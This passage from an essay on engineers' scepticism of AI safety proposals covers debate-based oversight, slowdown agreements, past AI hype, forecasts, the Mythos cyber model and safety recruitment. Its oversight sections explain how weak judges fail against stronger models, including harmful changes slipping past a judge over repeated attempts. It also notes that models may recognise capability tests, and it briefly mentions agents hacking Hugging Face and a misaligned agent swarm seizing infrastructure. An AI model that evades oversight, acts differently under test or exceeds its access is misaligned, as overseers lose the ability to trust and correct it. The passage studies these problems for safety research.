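B can expose any false total this way, and has nothing to expose if A told the truth. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, a judge can settle much harder questions through debate than by checking a single written argument. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

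Akbir Khan and colleagues later had language models debate questions about short stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations that had been checked against the story. Model judges chose the correct answer from two options 76% of the time, up from 48% with no help, and human judges did so 88% of the time, up from 60%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which was encouraging because many people had expected persuasive models to mislead judges.

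Khan's judges, however, were weak only because they had not read the story. An accurate quotation can make up for that, but it helps less when a judge has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning, as people would be unable to with a system far more capable than themselves. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of weakness in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Judges who lacked the text did better with debate than unaided. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

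A larger gap in ability makes oversight less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, rated models as overseers and as opponents on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead would expect to score about 91%. When the opponent was 400 points stronger than the overseer, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, including one about hidden flaws in code.

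Whether such rates are good enough depends on how the judge is used. A judge who is right 76% of the time might be a useful source of feedback in training, where errors partly average out, but would be a poor guard against harmful changes to a program. If 24% of harmful changes get past the judge and an agent makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%.

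Debate also has a theoretical problem that a more patient judge couldn't solve. B could always find the false half in the adding game, but in a real dispute B may know that a conclusion is false without being able to say which of many plausible steps is wrong. The judge then can't distinguish B from someone making a groundless complaint about a sound argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different form of debate in 2025 that avoids this problem, but their proof assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of individual steps.

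Software can now check formal mathematical proofs nearly perfectly, so debate is hardly necessary there. Debate is most needed for open-ended work with no such check, which also has the least experimental evidence. The debaters in these experiments were much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the results, whether for or against debate, may not apply to those models.

### A coordinated slowdown

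When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, sceptics, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked what anyone would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models are capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This answers part of Marta's objection to working early, since the systems available for study now show some of the behaviour that worries people. The argument still depends on the assumption that the lessons will carry over to far more capable systems.

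Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. In November, he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

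Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, want much more than this. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until development can safely continue. The objection that a halt would deny people new medicines is much weaker against Amodei's version than against theirs.

An agreement to slow AI development needs a definition of "slow" that can be verified. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) list several candidates, including limits on capabilities, computing power or the resources that go into new systems. Computing power is probably the easiest to check, since large data centres are hard to hide. But a limit on computing power would not cover progress from better algorithms, and a limit on capabilities would depend on tests that models may recognise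 as tests.

Outside evaluators could check much more with access to a company's logs and internal messages than from its published reports alone. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's own reports can't replace outside evaluation, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) also singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. But evaluators can't inspect a secret government project or a company that refuses them access. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and even the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the necessary tools don't yet exist.

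President Trump rejected a slowdown because it might let China catch up. According to TechRadar, he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials and advisers also rejected it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, as saying in December that "development is paramount".

Better verification would overcome some forms of competition but not others. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes as follows, in invented units.

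| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 0 |
| Company races, if winning brings little | 6 | 4 |
| Company races, if winning brings dominance | 12 | 4 |

Let *q* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow down. Slowing is worth 10*q* on average. If winning brings little, racing is worth 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), and slowing is better whenever *q* is above 50%. Inspections that raise *q* could then be enough to sustain an agreement.

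If winning brings dominance, racing is worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is always more than the 10*q* from slowing down. Even a company that fully trusts its rival does better by racing, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. If the rival is certain to slow down, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough if inspectors caught every cheat, and just over 4 if they caught half.

Much of the disagreement about feasibility is about which row describes the world. Trump's remark fits the last row. Amodei warns that within 6–12 months a badly aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the world's internet infrastructure, and people who share that fear have reason to doubt that a reckless winner would benefit from winning. Either country could find evidence for that view in its own incidents, and Singer thinks China's position may change if its models begin to show signs of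 catastrophic risk.

John Strand, the owner of an American security firm, told TechRadar that the two countries have enormous incentives to keep going, and that restrictions in one company or country will have trouble lasting. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals did eventually discuss limits. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an agreement on AI could be even harder to reach than the nuclear treaties were.

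Domestic obstacles may be easier to remove, but they are more immediate. American antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing on a slower pace, so companies probably need help from the government, which has so far declined to give it. Leicht adds that if one major developer defects, almost all of the risk remains.

One objection concerns motives, since a slowdown suits whoever is ahead when it starts. In his essay, Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also asks Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese experts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, concluded that both sides of the American debate want to contain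 China. Strand had also suspected that the companies' calls were "purely performative".

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and the fairest test is what its proposers would have to give up. Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it left the steps that would slow it down dependent on other companies and governments. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require audits and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and described some first voluntary steps towards them. These laws would bind Anthropic too. Suspicion about motives is a good reason to prefer rules that outsiders can enforce, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented or that slower development would fail to reduce it.

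### Objections of principle and of cost

Objections that a proposal would take too many resources can disappear quickly. For decades, a decisive practical argument against formal guarantees was that writing proofs took too much expert labour, but AI removed much of that labour within about two years. The complaint that a pause would leave researchers with nothing useful to study has weakened too. An engineer who formed either view in 2023 should reconsider it. The difficulty of verifying a slowdown is probably also one of resources, at least within cooperating countries, but nobody has yet shown that the tools work.

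More proofs or computing power won't fix a specification whose writers forgot a harm, or help an honest debater who can't find the flaw in an argument. These objections of principle limit what a method can promise, but a plan that combines several methods might work despite them. The doubt about whether a network contains one true set of human concepts may also be an objection of principle, although the evidence so far shows only that one popular tool doesn't find such a set. Competition is an objection of principle only if a developer does better by racing even when it can trust its rival to slow down.

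## Whether past hype explains the scepticism

A practitioner can doubt ambitious safety proposals without examining their proofs or experiments, because earlier claims about AI did not come true. If this explains most of the doubt, technical replies to particular objections will change few minds. Nearly all the survey evidence on this comes from published researchers rather than working engineers.

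### A history of missed promises

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A program with 10 options at each step must check 1,000 sequences to plan three steps ahead, and a trillion to plan twelve. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. Most British universities lost their funding for AI, and American military funders became less generous at about the same time.

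Companies revived the field in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed badly in situations their developers hadn't foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and then much of the expert systems business collapsed too.

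Younger practitioners are more likely to remember the promises about self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Both missed their dates. Driverless taxis did arrive, but late and in few places. Waymo, a sister company of Google, started carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and later expanded to other cities.

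### Reasoning from a reference class

Someone who cites this history is reasoning from a reference class, which means judging a new claim by how similar past claims fared. If a builder says a kitchen will take six weeks, the customer could study the plans, but would probably learn more from hearing that the builder's last ten kitchens took ten weeks on average.

The method works when the new case shares whatever made the old ones fail. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion is a poor guide to language models, which don't work by checking every possible sequence. But companies still need to impress investors, much as they did in the 1980s. Past hype is therefore a better reason to distrust a launch date than to distrust an argument about how trained systems behave. A record of delays also supports waiting, as Marta would prefer, more than it supports having no plan.

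The reference class must also include successes, which are easy to forget. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol less than two years later. Someone who looks only at broken promises will expect AI to be late, and someone who looks only at premature claims about what machines can't do will expect it early, because neither has a random sample of past predictions.

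Even a fair reference class gives only a starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new flagship models has some dangerous ability, so the odds are 1 to 9. The developer would issue a warning in 90% of cases if the model were dangerous, but also in 60% of cases if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. A warning then multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 10% to only 14%. If outsiders then get a test result that is eight times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, the odds rise to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, so a sceptic who reasonably gave the warning little weight could not reasonably dismiss the test result.

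### Age, worry about hype and changes of mind

If remembering past hype makes researchers sceptical, older researchers should be more sceptical, because they have lived through more of it. Grace and colleagues compared the share of respondents in each group who, in 2023, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and the groups overlap.

| Respondents | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
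| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. The figures do fall steadily with time in the field, as the hype explanation predicts, but nearly half of the most experienced group still gave at least 5%. The table doesn't give the size of each group. If only 50 people had 20 years' experience, chance could move their figure by about 14 points either way. Time in the field also had no significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence.

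The most disillusioned veterans may be missing from these figures. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and some researchers discouraged by the earlier collapses must have left AI.

Few respondents could remember those collapses. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI, and even someone with 20 years' experience in 2023 had started long after the expert systems market failed. In 2023, 60% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said the first half. If past hype influences these researchers, most of them must have learned about it second-hand or have more recent episodes in mind.

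People who worry about hype should also be more likely to doubt that AGI is coming. O'Donovan and colleagues found this in the London survey, where 10% of those who doubted AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was inevitable.

This fits the hype explanation, but it would also be true if history played no part. A researcher who sees a technical obstacle to AGI will naturally think that companies promising it are exaggerating, so the doubt may cause the worry about hype. The label "hype" also covered complaints that did not mention past cycles. Respondents in firms mentioned hype more often than those in universities and the public sector (7% compared with 4%), perhaps because they hear more sales talk. The Gates interviewees who thought AGI would never arrive most often gave a technical reason.

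People who doubt AI because it has always fallen short should reconsider when it overtakes their forecasts. Researchers as a group did so after ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. Their forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year.

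Researchers' average estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes fell in the same year that their expectations of progress rose. If disbelief in AI's abilities had been keeping this estimate low, it should have risen as the disbelief weakened. Memory of hype may well make researchers suspicious of dates and company announcements, but it probably explains little of their disagreement about danger.

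### Forecasts from 2023 and what happened

Past hype could justify the scepticism even if it didn't cause it. If AI usually disappoints, forecasts that looked cautious in 2023 should still look cautious, or even too bold. For some milestones, the table shows the date by which AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 50% chance of success, and where each milestone stood in early December 2026. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a leading company could build a system for it within a year, even if the company chose not to.

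| Milestone | 2023 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No known case |
| Carry out a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference | 2042 | Disputed |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs yes, but people still choose many of the problems |
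| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done, though with some human help |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Not reached |
| Automate every occupation | 2116 | Not reached |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*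 (2026).

Under the survey's strict wording, the AI had to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work. The fluid flow solution comes closer to meeting the survey's wording, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the solution's method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if neither result fully qualifies, 2050 is hard to defend.

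The respondents were also wrong about the order in which AI would learn to do things. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a famous problem. By December 2026 AI had solved famous problems, and no AI-written novel was known to have become a bestseller.

Neither the forecast for house wiring nor the two for general human-level ability have yet been proven wrong. The forecast for research papers may also hold, because AI-written papers have had mixed results with reviewers. The surprises are concentrated in mathematics, where computers can check the answers. They probably share a single cause, so they count as one large forecasting error rather than several. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks in the survey, including those where AI has made little progress.

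These forecasts came from researchers in general, but accusations of hype are usually aimed at enthusiasts, so a better test is how enthusiasts' forecasts turned out. The research group Epoch AI checked predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom the website AI Digest had recruited through its newsletter and X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome.

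These forecasters erred in both directions, whereas they should have predicted too much progress if enthusiasts usually exaggerate. They expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They overestimated performance on a test of software repair (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved) and underestimated it on a test of hacking skills (62% predicted, 82% achieved). They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

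The enthusiasts overestimated public alarm. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. One year is a short period for judging forecasts, and test scores measure usefulness poorly. But people with short timelines and serious fears did not show the consistent exaggeration their critics would expect.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

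Sceptics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Two cases seven years apart allow a comparison.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version, with 124 million of the full model's 1.56 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that this staged release left time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

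According to CSET, many machine learning researchers saw the decision as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it. In posts reproduced by The Next Web, the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the full model but that, to Gardner's knowledge, no researchers had. The digital rights group EFF made a similar complaint and cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

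In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, agreed with critics that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. But he thought that showing what was possible mattered more than a new algorithm, and that the model could help people spread disinformation. He estimated that another organisation could copy it within a few months for about $100,000, so withholding it would give people some time to prepare. But it would also keep the model from small groups that might build defences, while a foreign government could easily afford its own. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release it.

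The evidence that followed was mixed. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding was based on the smaller versions, and OpenAI admitted it could not know about every threat. The feared wave of abuse had not appeared, but OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

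In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The company said the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting such flaws. NewsX reported that the computer scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "BS from self-delusion". In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quotes an expert who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

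Anthropic also had a commercial motive. According to Fortune (2026), it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public in June, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares on the stock market. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the release doesn't prove that the earlier caution was insincere.

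By then outsiders had their own evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute's tests couldn't show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Some sceptics had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI traced this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks so easy that both models nearly reached the maximum score.

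Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in a known example is easier than finding it in a large program.

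Epoch AI concluded that Mythos' cyber abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about the model's ability to exploit security flaws, but its ability to find them remained unproven. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, whose own video about Mythos had drawn accusations of alarmism, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

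The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview looked alike when the companies made them, but outsiders could check the second much sooner. GPT-2's danger depended on how people would choose to use it, so outsiders had to wait to find out. Testers can measure within weeks how well a model breaks into software. Treating Mythos Preview as another GPT-2 was a reasonable first guess in April, but by June a sceptic would have had to account for the benchmark results.

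Some working engineers had better evidence than history or benchmarks, because they saw what Mythos Preview did with their own code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Their assessments may differ because other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly.

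## Effects on recruitment and public statements by staff

People who doubt ambitious safety proposals have little reason to apply to work on them, so widespread scepticism could leave safety research short of skilled people. Nobody has measured how many stay away for this reason, but records from training programmes and conferences show roughly where the field is short of people.

### From application to job at MATS

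The MATS fellowship pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. For summer 2026, it offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks that summer's applicants through selection.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
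| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or similar interest from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

These fellows finished only in August, so their later jobs have to be estimated from earlier groups. MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. At that rate, the summer's offers would produce about 100 safety researchers, or fewer than one for every 20 applicants.

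The 80% figure is hard to check. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, but warns that successful ones were more likely to reply. Its results table implies that 95% of 106 respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier companies, so at least three-quarters must have been counted in both groups. Some of them may work on safety teams inside companies, but the commentary beside the table puts the share at safety organisations lower, between 50% and somewhat over 80%.

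AI safety has no shortage of willing beginners. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. If scepticism deters as many people as now apply, removing it would double applications to 4,406, but MATS would still have 126 places, and the chance of an offer would fall from 5.7% to 2.9%. Adding places requires more mentors and money. To expand, MATS has begun running three fellowships a year instead of two.

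A larger applicant pool could still produce better fellows. MATS (2026) reviewed its selection process and concluded that the quality of applicants limits the programme more than its method of choosing among them. If the best engineers are also the most sceptical, the programme could lose a lot when they don't apply. But MATS might not recognise them if they did. Information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the year. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who was admitted, but not how mentors later rated them.

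### Reaching established researchers

Most MATS fellows are early in their careers. Arkose, a small non-profit, tried to recruit people who were further along. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, 179 of whom it found by e-mailing authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The calls averaged 37 minutes and covered catastrophic risks, research close to the person's own expertise, and possible jobs or funding.

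Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded. This isn't good evidence of hostility, because Gates got fewer than 5% to agree to paid interviews with an invitation that didn't mention safety.

Just over half of the people Arkose called gave feedback right afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Even if the call helped none of the others, that is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone called. However, they had all chosen to take the call, and Arkose published little about what they did next, to protect their privacy. Similarly, half of the participants in the Gates interviews said the interviews had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

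Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise money. It had asked for at least $200,000 to continue. The immediate problem was not a shortage of interested researchers. Most funders gave no reason for refusing, and Arkose's staff could only guess that the funders feared clumsy outreach would put off senior researchers.

Many established researchers have moved into safety without any such programme. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. It counted work on fairness and on factual errors separately from safety.

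| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Known safety organisations or funders supported five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but only about 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Even if the count missed some connections, most of the growth came from researchers outside dedicated safety organisations. Scepticism has evidently not stopped published researchers from entering the field in large numbers.

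Researchers entering AI safety have mostly chosen the parts that resemble ordinary machine learning. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 28% are on interpretability, 25% are on attacks on models or how to make models withstand them, and 7% are on scalable oversight. Only nine papers concern "control", which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were working against its developers. A researcher can write any of these papers without accepting an argument about extinction, so the growth is better evidence of rising interest in safety problems than of researchers coming to accept the larger claims.

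Safety's share of all AI research is probably lower than its share at these three conferences. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, put it at about 2% for 2018 to 2023, using a very broad definition of safety. Those data end before most of the growth at the conferences.

### Pay, posts and culture

Someone who is convinced by the arguments may still have good reasons not to work on safety. Suppose Marta, the invented engineer at the telephone company, changes her mind and wants to work on scalable oversight. The MATS stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing, but it lasts only 12 weeks and she would have to leave a permanent job. She could do a doctorate instead, but Transformer reports that the average stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. Low pay pushes people out of universities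 and non-profits, but not necessarily out of safety research, because frontier companies hire safety researchers too.

Senior people are also scarce. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so it can't grow much without more mentors. Nobody appears to have published a count of senior vacancies in safety research, and it is unclear how many experienced engineers would apply if there were more vacancies.

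Academics need publications, but much of the safety community has treated publishing as optional. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for work on the newest models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at conferences, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. Sceptical academics may therefore never see these researchers' best work in a form they trust.

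A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who check papers before release, and said that people avoid projects they don't expect to be approved. An academic who wants to publish freely could reasonably turn down a safety job there even if they agree entirely about the danger of AI.

The field's culture may also put people off. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community formed around effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) and concern about existential risk. They looked at web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, which in their view both produce the community's knowledge and recruit its members.

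Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and then takes a job building language models. An engineer who first hears of the subject at 40 has missed most of these steps, and may not know the vocabulary or anybody who could recommend her. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and whose members risk coming to think alike.

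The study describes how people get in but can't show how many are kept out. The MATS records support part of its account. References from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference. They only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings, and most of that link arose because applicants with such references were stronger in other ways too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that choosing people he already knew was "just so much easier".

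Dislike of the AI safety community is hard to separate from doubt about its arguments. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

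Among beginners, the shortage of places clearly limits recruitment more than scepticism does. Scepticism probably matters more among experienced people, who have more to give up, but poor pay and an unfamiliar culture also deter them. A survey could separate these causes by asking researchers whether they would take a safety job with their present salary, seniority and freedom to publish. It could then ask those who would still refuse what they think of the arguments for safety work.

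### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Surveys of published researchers reach few staff at frontier companies, so public statements by these staff are some of the best evidence of what they think. The largest such statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools, both technical and for governance, that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances.

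The AI workers wanted "the option to buy time" rather than an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the statement, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

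The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 soon after, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by early August. The first day's list can be broken down by company.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Approximate staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,000 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 | 7% |
| Google | 191 | 200,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.1% |
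| Meta | 62 | – | – |
| Others | 18 | – | – |

The staff numbers are rough. Anthropic's comes from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, OpenAI's from Palazzolo's organisation chart in *OpenAI*, and Alphabet's from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). OpenAI was also hiring quickly, and Fortune (2026) reported plans for about 8,000 employees, which would reduce its share to 4%. Most of Alphabet's staff don't work on frontier AI, so the 0.1% doesn't indicate opinion at Google DeepMind.

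The list of signatories clearly extends beyond safety specialists. Only four of the first twenty people listed have titles that mention safety, alignment, resilience or interpretability. Later signatories include the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, OpenAI's lead for the systems used in initial training, and several salespeople and recruiters. An exact breakdown by role isn't possible, because 267 signatories were anonymous, many others gave no job title, and "Member of Technical Staff" can mean almost any technical job.

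Some signatories had published evidence against ambitious technical proposals. Neel Nanda signed, although his team at Google DeepMind had given up on full reverse engineering. Zachary Kenton and Joshua Engels also signed. Their experiments had shown how oversight can fail when the judge is weaker than the system it judges. These signatures are a good reason not to treat doubt about a particular method as doubt about the danger.

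Signing was less risky for some people than for others. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive also signed it. Employees of the two companies risked little by signing, and some may have felt pressure to sign. Meta's employees had more reason for caution. The company's chief scientist signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

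An earlier letter gives some idea of how much an employer's approval matters. In February, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees signed a call for limits on military AI within days of its release. The July statement drew only slightly more signatures from Google employees, but about eight times as many from OpenAI employees. Official support may explain part of OpenAI's increase, although the two statements covered different subjects and the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed many people shortly before the July statement.

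The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied to the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop". This is a fair challenge to a chief executive who signed, but an engineer who signed can only persuade colleagues or leave.

Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by the end of the first day. Some may have disagreed with the request, and others may have thought it too weak, feared attention or never opened the link. Silence is especially hard to interpret at a company that checks what its staff publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" than warnings about its downsides.

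### Resignations and testimonies

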